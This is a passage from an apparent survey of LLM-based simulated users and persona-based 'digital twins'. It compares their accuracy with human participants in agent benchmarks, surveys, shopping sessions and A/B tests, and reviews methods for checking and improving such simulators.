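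An evaluator who needs an absolute success rate has to measure it with people, or at least use people to measure the error of the simulator being used. A correction based on one group of speakers may not hold for another. In the first study, a correction from SAE speakers would have been close to zero and would have left the estimate for AAVE speakers about 11 points too high.

### Types of failure

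Simulated runs also misrepresent why conversations fail. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was at fault. With simulated users, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of failures and the user alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%.

They also used the scoring code to classify errors over all the conversations, failed or not:

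| Error in the conversation | Simulated users | SAE speakers | AAVE speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action with a wrong argument | 32.2% | 25.2% | 39.0% |
| Missing action | 17.8% | 18.5% | 23.0% |
| Unnecessary action | 5.6% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Required information missing or wrong | 31.4% | 16.2% | 15.5% |

A developer who saw only the simulated conversations would put a lot of work into making the agent report facts correctly. That would be worthwhile, but such errors were only half as common with people as with simulated users. Unnecessary actions were nearly twice as common with people, and could easily be more harmful, since they include changes to an order that aren't part of the expected outcome.

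The role-playing objection matters most here because some of the 62.2% will be cases where participants misread their instructions, a mistake with no exact equivalent for real customers. Misunderstandings and half-answered questions also happen with real customers. An agent could prevent both kinds of failure by repeating the details of an order before changing it, so the result is still useful to a developer. It is much less useful as an estimate of how often real customers cause an agent to fail.

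### Rankings

Many evaluators care less about an agent's exact success rate than about which of two agents is better. If s is an agent's success rate with people and b is the amount by which simulation overstates it, the simulated difference between agents A and B is

(s_A − s_B) + (b_A − b_B).

If simulated users are easier to serve than people, the ranking of two agents stays the same when both success rates rise equally, but it can change when one agent benefits more. Suppose a careful agent succeeds with 64% of people and 70% of simulated users, while a hasty agent that rarely asks questions succeeds with 60% and 74%. The hasty agent would be four points ahead in simulation but four points behind with people.

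Neither τ-bench study can show how often this happens, because people talked to only one agent in each. Zhou and colleagues repeated their test with five of the simulators and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. The simulators ranked in much the same order on the index, but no people talked to the new agent, so the repeat test doesn't show how people would have ranked the two agents.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models using 909 conversations with 107 people. In each conversation, a person worked either on a mathematics problem with the model as tutor or on a document, such as an email or a story, with the model's help. People rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same models, and a second version of GPT-4o rated the new conversations.

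Dou and colleagues tried adding a profile of each user to the simulator's prompt. The profile could describe the user's knowledge or preferences, how they write, and how they interact, such as whether they ask for clarification. Interaction style alone worked best for tutoring, and the full profile for documents. The researchers compared simulated and human ratings over 27 groups, formed by splitting each assistant's conversations by difficulty or type of document, and over the nine assistants as a whole. These are the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

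| Comparison | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The first row is good evidence that a profile, unlike the persona prompt that failed on τ-bench, can bring simulated ratings closer to human ones. But GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was supposed to match. If a bad tutor frustrated a student, the profile may have recorded that frustration, and the simulated student would then have been frustrated with the same tutor. A new assistant has no earlier conversations from which to extract such a profile.

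The second row matters more for ranking. In tutoring, the simulator put the nine assistants in almost the right order without any profile. In document creation, it mostly failed to do so because people gave seven of the nine assistants average scores between 8.45 and 8.82, which leaves hardly any order to recover. Even two people who used the same assistant on the same topic differed by more than a point 42% of the time. The simulator did identify the one assistant that people clearly disliked. A simulated ranking can therefore separate a good agent from a bad one but still be useless for choosing between the top two.

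The error also differed between assistants. In tutoring, Mistral Large 2 scored 7.20 with people and 8.08 in the later simulated benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 8.20 to 8.66, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 6.70 to 6.48. The simulated user may not have caused all of these changes, because the problems were not identical and a model replaced people as both user and rater. But an error that varies by about a point between assistants is large enough to reverse a close comparison.

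Other results fall between the two rows of the SimulatorArena table. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues (not the team behind the User-Sim Index) ranked nine agents by how satisfied real users were when the agents built things for them. These users had their own projects, so the role-playing objection doesn't apply. The best simulator put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the real users did, and another got about 26 right, compared with 18 expected from guessing. The same language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, which may have made the two rankings more alike.

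Rankings are least reliable once a developer has trained an agent on the simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant on conversations with a language model instructed to play the user. The trained assistant scored higher with that simulator than the original did, but 283 people in a comparison preferred it to the original only 50.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. When the assistant was trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the resulting assistant to the original 58.1% of the time.

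A sensible compromise is to compare agents broadly in simulation and then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, as the User-Sim Index paper recommends. If two agents each have 200 conversations with people, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is at most about five percentage points. That is precise enough to catch a reversal between agents whose success rates differ by 15 points or more, but not to tell which agent is better when they differ by three. At the $5.33 to $6.50 per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, the 400 conversations would cost about $2,100 to $2,600.

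## Whether personas predict what individuals and groups do

In the τ-bench studies, people and models both played invented customers. A stronger claim is that a model with the right persona can stand in for a real person, so a company could ask simulated customers about a product, a price or an advertisement. Several companies already sell this service, according to *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026).

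The claim that personas predict behavior combines three predictions: what one person will choose, how choices are distributed in a group, and how a change to the product or message will alter those choices. Replacing one customer-service agent with another is one such change.

A simulator can predict a group's behavior well and individuals' behavior poorly, or the reverse. Suppose 70% of people accept an offer. If each simulated user accepts at random 70% of the time, the group's acceptance rate is right, but the simulated choice matches the real person's only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If every simulated user accepts, 70% of the choices match, but the group's acceptance rate is 100% and the simulation shows none of the variation among real people.

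Suppose a better offer raises real acceptance from 70% to 75%. A simulator that predicts 80% and 85% gets the five-point effect right, even though both rates are ten points too high. A simulator that predicts 73% and 72% is within three points of each rate, but it predicts a drop, so a company relying on it would keep the old offer.

### Interviews with a thousand people

The best-known test of individual prediction is Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the measures. A language model then used what each person had told the researchers to predict that person's answers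 to other questions. The study first appeared in 2024, and its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5.

Participants repeated their own answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, only 79.5% of the time. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this figure to get a normalised accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the original version of the study became known for a normalised accuracy of about 85% with interviews, compared with about 70% with demographics alone. The 85% is relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers, so it isn't the percentage of answers the model got right.

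The current version gives these results. The last column sets the most common answer at 0% and people's own consistency at 100%.

| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | – |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
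| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographic personas reach a normalised accuracy of 76%, only slightly better than giving everybody the most common answer. The interviews and surveys improve accuracy much more than demographics do. With both, the language model matched the 72.6% accuracy of a conventional statistical model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. The language model didn't need those answers, so a researcher could also use it for a question nobody has asked yet.

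Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%, so people's own consistency is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit on a model's accuracy. For example, someone who answers independently each time, with yes 70% of the time and no otherwise, would give the same answer twice 58% of the time. A model that always predicts yes would be right 70% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 121%.

Part of the gain comes from answers the interviews already reveal. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Using this information is a legitimate way to predict survey answers, but it will help less with questions further from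 what the person talked about.

### Digital twins in new studies

A digital twin is a persona built from one real person's data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other matters. They then tested the twins on less familiar topics by inviting the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms and their willingness to share misinformation.

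They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether people with higher scores have twins with higher scores.

| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
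| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The personal data made no significant difference to accuracy compared with demographics, but it improved the correlation. For example, suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly. A company could use that ranking to choose whom to contact, although a correlation of 0.20 makes it a very rough guide.

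The twins were not much better at predicting group averages. Their average answer differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues estimate that surveying roughly ten people would have been as accurate.

These results look much worse than those from the interviews. Park and colleagues used a newer model, which may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation was 0.23. The kind of question probably matters more. Park and colleagues mostly predicted social attitudes from what people had said about their lives and other attitudes, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Newer work has made twins cheaper to build but has not resolved the discrepancy. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built twins from customer data of the kind firms already hold,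 and their accuracy and correlations were of the same order as those of twins made from purpose-built surveys or interviews.

Familiar experiments can make twins seem more accurate than they are. Peng and colleagues' twins strongly preferred the default in a classic experiment on default options, as the published literature would predict, but not in a new experiment on the same effect.

### Too little variation and too much stereotype

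Simulated people tend to differ from one another less than real people do. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. But when a persona states somebody's politics or nationality, models often exaggerate how much it matters. Both can be true because the variation in a population has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | g]) + E[Var(Y | g)].

The first part is the variation between the averages of groups g, and the second is the variation among people within a group. Models can overstate the first while understating the second.

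Simulated voters can match overall support for a policy while exaggerating how much support depends on party. If 60% of one party's voters and 40% of an equally large party's voters support a policy, overall support is 50% and party explains only 4% of the variation. If every simulated voter of the first party supports the policy and every simulated voter of the second opposes it, overall support is still 50%, but party explains all of the variation. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

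An agent test with demographic personas could therefore show large differences that don't exist between real groups of customers. Weighting the groups by their share of traffic wouldn't fix this, because it can't restore the variation within each group. Simulated speakers also couldn't establish a gap like the one Seshadri and colleagues found between dialect groups.

Richer data makes personas more like the people they represent, but studies disagree on how much. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.70 times that of people's answers when personas were built from demographics alone, and 0.87 times when they were built from interviews and surveys. The demographic personas agreed with a model given no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the person 61% of the time. Personas built from interviews and surveys agreed with that model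 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were still closer to demographic personas than to the people they represented, even though each twin was given more than 500 of the person's answers.

Models can still predict how groups differ. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model small enough to run on a laptop correctly predicted the direction of 84.3% of group differences in opinion surveys, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model. On held-out questions from surveys of a kind it had trained on, about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. This was a small improvement on using the national figure for every group, which would have given 5.6%.

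### From answers to actions

Survey questions offer a few fixed answers, and many attitudes are stable, but what people do also depends on their situation and what they would have to give up. In Park and colleagues' economic games, participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average prediction error was 0.27 for personas based on demographics and 0.29 for those based on interviews and surveys, compared with 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone.

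Participants' own choices two weeks later correlated at 0.90 with their first ones, so the choices could be predicted in principle. But the simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money, and interviewing participants for two hours didn't change that. People may describe their values accurately and still act differently when money is at stake.

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made a more detailed comparison, using 31,865 real Amazon shopping sessions from 3,526 people. At each step, a model received the pages and actions so far and predicted the shopper's next action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real action exactly, including the product clicked or the words typed into the search box.

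The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted the shopper's next action correctly 11.9% of the time. A much smaller Qwen model trained on other sessions reached 17.3%. Starting each prediction from what the shopper had really done made the test easier, because errors couldn't build up. But the models saw simplified page code instead of product photos and had no description of the shopper, which made prediction harder. Exact matching also penalized reasonable alternatives, and some human actions, such as typos, are close to random.

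The kinds of error are more informative than the 11.9%. Real shoppers searched 2.8 times per session on average, often to correct or refine a query. After searching for "disney gift", one person searched for "disney gift card", while Claude clicked on a gift card in the existing results. Prompted models also used filters too much and bought too often (only 14% of real sessions ended in a purchase), perhaps because their developers train them to complete tasks.

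Lu and colleagues measured how well models predicted whether a session would end in a purchase, using an F1 score, which penalizes both missed purchases and false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20% and the trained Qwen model scored 34%. Predicting a purchase every time would have scored about 24% if purchases were as common in the test sessions as in the whole dataset.

Personas do seem to help on *OPeRA* (2025), a smaller dataset that combines shopping sessions with the shoppers' profiles and stated reasons. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) found that, on part of this dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted actions better with a persona than without one. Its best result, 25.7%, came from using a persona inferred by a model, which did better than the one based on the shopper's own interview and profile.

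### Simulated product experiments

Companies often run A/B tests, in which some customers see the old version of something and others see the new one. Lu and colleagues considered models too inaccurate to simulate these tests. In two 2026 studies, however, models predicted the direction of most results. This is possible because errors about individuals can cancel out when the two versions are compared.

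Li, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *SimGym*, simulated theme changes in 50 online shops on Shopify. They built personas from records of each shop's earlier visitors, covering traits such as price sensitivity and how much the visitor explores. For each shop, 600 simulated shoppers used a browser to visit the old and new designs. In 77% of shops (95% interval 66% to 87%), the simulation correctly predicted whether the share of sessions with an item added to the cart would rise or fall. The correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.55.

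When Li and colleagues removed the behavioural profile and left only a shopping goal, the simulation was right in 44% of shops, no better than guessing. This is some of the best evidence that personas can matter, and these personas came from the behaviour of the same shops' customers. However, they chose shops with substantial design changes and excluded those where promotions or price changes might have obscured the effect. Smaller design changes, or ones that coincide with promotions or price changes, would be harder to predict.

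At Amazon, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, showed 935 personas screenshots from 40 past tests and had each one rate both versions. These are the shares of tests in which they predicted the right winner:

| Persona | Clicks (20 tests) | Subscriptions (20 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Based on shopping behaviour | 75% | 80% |
| Demographics only | 65% | 30% |
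| None | 45% | 65% |

With 20 tests in each column, the standard errors are around 10 points. Accuracy fell to 40% and 45% when personas rated each version separately instead of side by side. With the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 78% of all 40 tests and Claude Opus on 60%. Benomar and colleagues chose the question format using the same 40 tests, so the best figures are probably somewhat too high. They also excluded tests without a clear real result, and in their experiments with public ratings data, accuracy fell as the real difference got smaller.

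They propose using the simulation to decide which ideas to test on real customers. Suppose 30% of new designs are improvements and the simulation correctly classifies 77% of both good and bad designs. Then 0.231/(0.231 + 0.161) = 59% of the designs it predicts will be improvements really are. A company that tested only those designs would nearly double its share of successful tests, but it would discard 23% of its good ideas. If it launched them without a real test, about four in ten would not be improvements.

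The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulations with interviews and surveys exaggerated the standardized effect by a median factor of 4.9, and demographic personas by 8.2. A standardized effect is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, so reduced variation inflates it. But a standard deviation 0.70 times the real one would inflate it only 1.4 times, so the simulations must also have exaggerated the difference between groups. The simulated effects were still in roughly the right order of size. Their correlation with the real effects was 0.92, though with only five experiments the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99.

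Models can also underestimate human effects. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) found that a model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the human effect in data from A/B tests by the website Upworthy. No single correction factor would work for both overestimates and underestimates.

A simulated experiment can also go wrong if the treatment changes the simulated person. If a prompt offers a customer a luxury version of a product, the model may simulate a rich customer, even though the comparison group has the same persona. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) tested for this by checking characteristics that the treatment could not have affected, and found that they differed between conditions for several families of models. Specifying the relevant characteristics in the persona reduced the problem. An evaluator who tests two agents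 with the same persona could have the same problem, if one agent's manner causes the model to simulate a different customer.

Some of the most promising forecasts of effects don't use personas. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), models read the plans for economics studies and predicted 3,068 effects from 39 papers. The models could not have memorized the results, which came out after their training data ended. Their errors were small, and their stated ranges contained the true result about as often as they should. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 had earlier predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), Zhu, Hu and colleagues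 also had success with simulated participants, recovering the direction of the effects in three foreign-policy experiments, though not always their size.

### All three predictions in the same trial

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) separately scored predictions about individuals, groups and the effects of interventions in two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. In the Swedish trial, researchers offered some people 200 kronor and gave others various messages, then checked vaccination records. Batistoni and colleagues used language models both as released and after training on a pilot group, which was a random fifth of the participants. They tested the predictions on another 60%.

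| Prediction for Sweden | Group rates within sampling error | Improvement for individuals | Typical error for effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as released | 0% | 2% | 2.9 points |
| Four open models, as released | 0% | none (much worse) | 2.3–24.7 points |
| The same four, trained on the pilot | 83% | 15–17% | 2.3–3.0 points |
| Simple regression on the pilot | 83% | 18% | 2.1 points |
| Assuming no effect | – | – | 2.3 points |

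The third column shows how much each method reduced squared error compared with predicting the group's real vaccination rate for every member. After training, the models reproduced most group rates and could predict to some extent who would get vaccinated. But they estimated that the payment raised vaccination by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, while the effect in the test sample was 4.7 points. This mistake has little effect on individual accuracy, because a five-point effect changes the squared-error score by only about 0.002.

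The trial shows that matching the group rates is poor evidence that a model has learned the effects. The trained models had mostly copied the pilot, including its chance errors. A regression on the same pilot data did equally well, and nearly all its ability to predict individuals came from four questions about attitudes to vaccination. The trial can't rule out that the trained models are useful for predicting effects, because sampling noise in the human results could by itself produce a typical error of up to 3.5 points, which would make good and worthless forecasts look alike.

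In the other trial, in rural Ghana, the questionnaire had no such questions, and vaccination rates varied greatly between villages. The trained models learned which pilot villages had high rates, and the village's name explained 96% to 99% of the variation in their predictions there. In villages outside the pilot, the models' predictions for individuals were less accurate than using the group's average rate for everyone.

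## Checking and improving simulated users

A developer who changes a simulated user needs to know whether the new version is better. Most studies measure how closely a simulator resembles people or how well it follows its instructions, and assume that a bad simulator would score badly. Zhou and colleagues tested this assumption in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by damaging a working simulator in ten known ways and checking whether its scores fell.

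### Ten deliberate faults

They again replayed real sessions in which agents built things for people. For each session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a profile covering the user's goal, constraints, preferences and persona, and when the user would stop. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user twice with the same agent and the same first message, once normally and once with a fault in its profile, instructions or turn limit.

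Zhou and colleagues tried four sets of measures, adapted from SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together and the User-Sim Index. A measure detected a fault if it gave the faulty sessions lower scores and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. A set detected a fault if any of its measures did.

| Fault | What the simulated user does | Detected by |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses errors and accepts flawed work from one chosen agent | none |
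| Leftover grudge | Stays dissatisfied because the original agent was bad | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Approving broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts | SimulatorArena |
| Stopping early | Leaves after about half the original number of turns | SWE-Together |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Changed goal | Wants something different in one decisive respect | VISTA |
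| Lost constraints | Works from a profile with no hard requirements | SWE-Together |
| Changed style | Writes formally instead of tersely, for example | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Changed language | Switches language after the first message | SimulatorArena, VISTA |
| Co-debugging | Diagnoses bugs and suggests fixes for the agent | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults, VISTA detected five, and the User-Sim Index detected none.

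The index had a harder test than the others. It describes a whole group of conversations, so Zhou and colleagues could only compare its scores on samples of 100 sessions. The normal sample had to score higher in at least 97.5% of draws. It scored higher in 91% of draws for the changed style and 86% for co-debugging, both below the threshold.

A simulator that favours one agent distorts a comparison between agents more directly than any other fault. In SimulatorArena, the rank correlation between the simulator's agent ranking and the reference ranking was 0.03 lower when the simulator had a favourite, but the interval for this difference just included zero.

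The results for users who approve broken work are more worrying. Zhou and colleagues combined each set of measures into one score. When every user in a sample approved broken work, the combined scores for SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together were almost always higher for that sample than for the normal one. This is partly because some of the measures come from tests of agents. In SWE-Together, for example, the score rises when the user makes fewer corrections. A user who approves everything makes none, so a developer who kept only the highest-scoring sessions would end up with users who don't check the work.

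Reading the conversations isn't a reliable check either. Human raters who saw a normal and a faulty session side by side picked the faulty one 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. Guessing would score 50%. The raters did no better than chance on front-loading and were right only 68% of the time on the change of language. That change should have been easy to spot, so more attentive raters might do better.

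### Rankings, groups and single sessions

Zhou and colleagues then built their own set of measures, with three levels.

The first level checks whether simulated users rank agents as real users do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each of the user's reactions, and an agent's satisfaction score is

(accepted + stopped − corrected − rejected) / all labelled reactions.

Asking for additional work or changing direction counts as zero. Stopping counts as satisfaction, even if the user has given up in disgust.

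At the second level, the researchers compare the behaviour of simulated and real users as groups. One measure is the overlap between the kinds of message they send:

100 × Σₐ min(pₐ, qₐ),

where pₐ and qₐ are the shares of simulated and real messages of kind a. Suppose real users ask for changes in 50% of their messages, report bugs in 30% and tell the agent to proceed in 20%. If the simulated shares are 40%, 50% and 10%, the overlap is 40 + 30 + 10 = 80. The other measures cover the length and number of messages, how much more often users react negatively after an agent's error, and how much of the information comes from the user.

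At the third level, a language model compares each simulated session with the original and judges whether the simulated user kept the real user's goal, explicit requirements and persona, including their standards for the work.

Zhou and colleagues applied all three levels to six simulators on 351 real sessions in 23 languages. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three levels' scores, so a low score on one level lowers it.

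| Simulator | Agent ranking | Group behaviour | Single sessions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS, 9 billion parameters | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

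No simulator led at all three levels. The one that ranked the agents best came fourth in group behaviour and shared fourth place in single sessions. Its lead in ranking over the Sonnet 5 simulator amounts to four of the 36 pairs of agents. The methods also used different language models, so the table can't show which method would be best if they all used the same model.

The researchers' own simulators receive a profile listing the user's goal, constraints and persona, the three things the last level checks. A simulator with this profile can still break from its role. One real user with no coding background wanted a game overlay, but the Terra simulator playing him told the agent which line of code to fix. Across all sessions, Terra's messages contained code 3.5 times as often as real users' messages.

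The profile can also be wrong. In one session, an agent chose two speech models, and the profile recorded them as the user's requirements. A new agent could then lose marks for choosing other models that the real user would have accepted.

### Where the new measures fail

The new set of measures detected all ten faults, while the group measures alone detected only three. The perfect score is less impressive because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the measures in response to what the older sets had missed. Faults chosen by other researchers would be a fairer test.

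These measures can also give a better score to a worse simulator. When half the users in a sample approved broken work, the message-overlap measure gave that sample the higher score 83% of the time. It ranked the samples correctly every time only when all the users were faulty.

The likely reason is that the normal simulator already differed from people in the opposite direction. Suppose real users complain in 30% of their messages, the normal simulator in 40% and the faulty one in 10%. The normal simulator is off by 10 points. A half-and-half mixture complains in 25% of messages and is off by only 5, while the faulty simulator alone is off by 20. Stopping early also made the normal simulator's sessions look more realistic, because it talked for longer than real users. The single-session measures detected early stopping, but the best of them scored the normal session higher in only 56% of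 pairs, counting ties as half.

Selecting good sessions one at a time is even harder. At a threshold that accepted 5% of sessions with faults in the user's goal, constraints, style, language or role, the best measure accepted only 10% of normal sessions.

Even deciding what counts as faithful can be difficult. In one session, a beginner asked an agent to suggest a topic for a YouTube channel and accepted its idea of alternate history. In the simulated session, the user chose digital mysteries instead. The measures from VISTA and SWE-Together gave the simulated session the highest score, while the new set of measures classified the choice as a major change of goal. But the beginner had never asked for a particular topic, so a simulated user who insisted on alternate history would arguably have been less faithful.

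### Training a model on the user's side

Developers usually train chat models to write the assistant's messages. Naous and colleagues instead trained UserLM, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to write the user's next message, given the conversation so far and a description of the task.

Kantharuban and Mueller tested UserLM as a simulated customer on shop and airline tasks, and compared it with 483 human conversations on the same tasks from the User-Sim Index study. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded with 61% of people, 40% of customers played by an ordinary Llama model of the same size with a plain prompt, and 22% of customers played by UserLM. The user was at fault in 75% of the agent's failures with UserLM and 21% of its failures with people. In one conversation, UserLM gave item numbers that had no basis in the scenario.

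UserLM behaved in much more varied ways than the plain Llama model, and a classifier based on message features gave UserLM's conversations an average 56% probability of being human. But a language model comparing whole conversations could nearly always tell UserLM from a person.

These results come from the developers of a competing method, and a larger model trained in the same way might keep to its task better. More basically, UserLM takes no description of an individual, so an evaluator can't make it simulate an impatient customer or an expert. Anyone who wanted to use a better base model would also have to repeat the training.

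### Manuals from real chats

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a general-purpose model and change its instructions. They argue that hand-written personas make models overact. A model told to play an upset customer may add stage directions such as "sniffling", and different models exaggerate the same instruction in different ways.

The instructions come from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The researchers selected 21,637 English conversations with at least three turns and had GPT-4o write a manual of up to 15 commands for each user. Each command comes with examples from the user's own messages, which show how strong the habit should be. One manual tells the simulator to say "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating and quotes the user writing "hmm i think the older people". The researchers ended up with 7,275 manuals and added demographic details that users had mentioned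 or that a model had inferred.

To test the manuals, Zhu and colleagues simulated 600 real conversations with and without them. A judge model compared each simulated conversation with the original on five traits. With the manuals, the share of matches rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time in both conditions. For the other four traits, which concern personality, writing style, pacing and how users share information, the average rose from 7% to 33%, a big improvement that still left two thirds of the comparisons without a match.

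The test also gave the manuals some advantage. Zhu and colleagues removed any examples taken from the conversation under test but kept the commands. Only 70 of the 600 manuals came entirely from the user's other conversations, so most simulators had instructions partly based on the conversation they had to match. GPT-4o wrote the manuals, played both the user and the agent, and judged the results.

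In τ-bench, adding a randomly chosen manual lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.2 points in the airline domain and 3.5 points in the retail domain. Across six simulator models and the two domains, the changes ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3. Zhu and colleagues describe the manuals as a realistic stress test, but the experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether the lower success rates are closer to those with people.

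### A program that writes personas

The persona prompt that failed in the User-Sim Index study was handwritten. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for better instructions. Its method, Persona Policies (PPol), evolves a Python program that writes personas.

For each task, the program chooses a set of users with different combinations of behaviours, then writes detailed instructions for each. The instructions change how the user communicates but not the goal. The simulated users then talk to an agent, and a score determines which versions of the program are kept. Another model reads some of the best and worst conversations and explains what made them seem human or artificial. A language model then uses the explanation to edit the program.

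The score is

M = λ_h H + λ_b B, with λ_h + λ_b = 1.

H is the average probability, according to a classifier, that the conversations are human. The classifier uses 19 features of the user's messages, such as their length and how often they express doubt. B measures coverage, which is high when every real user has a similar simulated user and every simulated user resembles a real one:

B = max(0, 1 − e/(2d)).

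Here e is the average distance from a real user to the nearest simulated one plus the average distance from a simulated user to the nearest real one, and d is the average distance between real users. Without B, the search could converge on a single convincing type of customer.

The starting program used general traits such as "terse" and "ambiguous". The evolved programs gave more specific instructions, such as not mentioning an order number in the first message or answering only one of the agent's questions at a time. With a Qwen3 model as the shop's customer, the plain simulator scored 0.08, the starting program 0.19, and the evolved program 0.69, so most of the improvement came from the search. Real people scored 0.78. Across the models and domains tested, the gain over the plain simulator was 33 to 62 points on a scale of 100.

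This final test used new tasks, but part of the score came from the classifier that had guided the search, so a separate check by human raters is important. The 16 raters judged PPol's users to be human 80.4% of the time and the plain simulator's users 46.5% of the time.

Chopra and colleagues also trained agents on successful conversations, but did not test them with people. Adding PPol conversations to the training data raised average success with four kinds of difficult simulated user from 21.3% to 25.0%, which they report as a 17% improvement. With 40 test tasks per kind of user and one run each, that is an increase from 34 to 40 successes out of 160, which could easily be chance.

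### Turning conversations into vectors

Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, represents the user's behaviour in each conversation as a vector (a list of numbers). Unlike manuals, which describe recorded users, CUE can also generate vectors for users nobody has recorded. Its training data consist of about 170,000 conversations, mostly task-oriented dialogues such as bookings.

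1. At selected points in a real conversation, four language models write what they would have said as the user.
2. GPT-5.4 mini compares the real messages with these and with conversations by other people. It writes commands describing how this user differs from both. Automatic checks reject commands that mention products, account details or other specifics of the task.
3. One network learns to compress a conversation into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and another learns to turn the vector back into commands.
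4. To simulate a user, the program adds the commands and eight example messages from similar conversations to the simulator's usual prompt.

The vector can come from a model that generates new vectors or from a recorded conversation, in which case CUE tries to replay that user. Because the output is ordinary text, CUE works with different language models without retraining.

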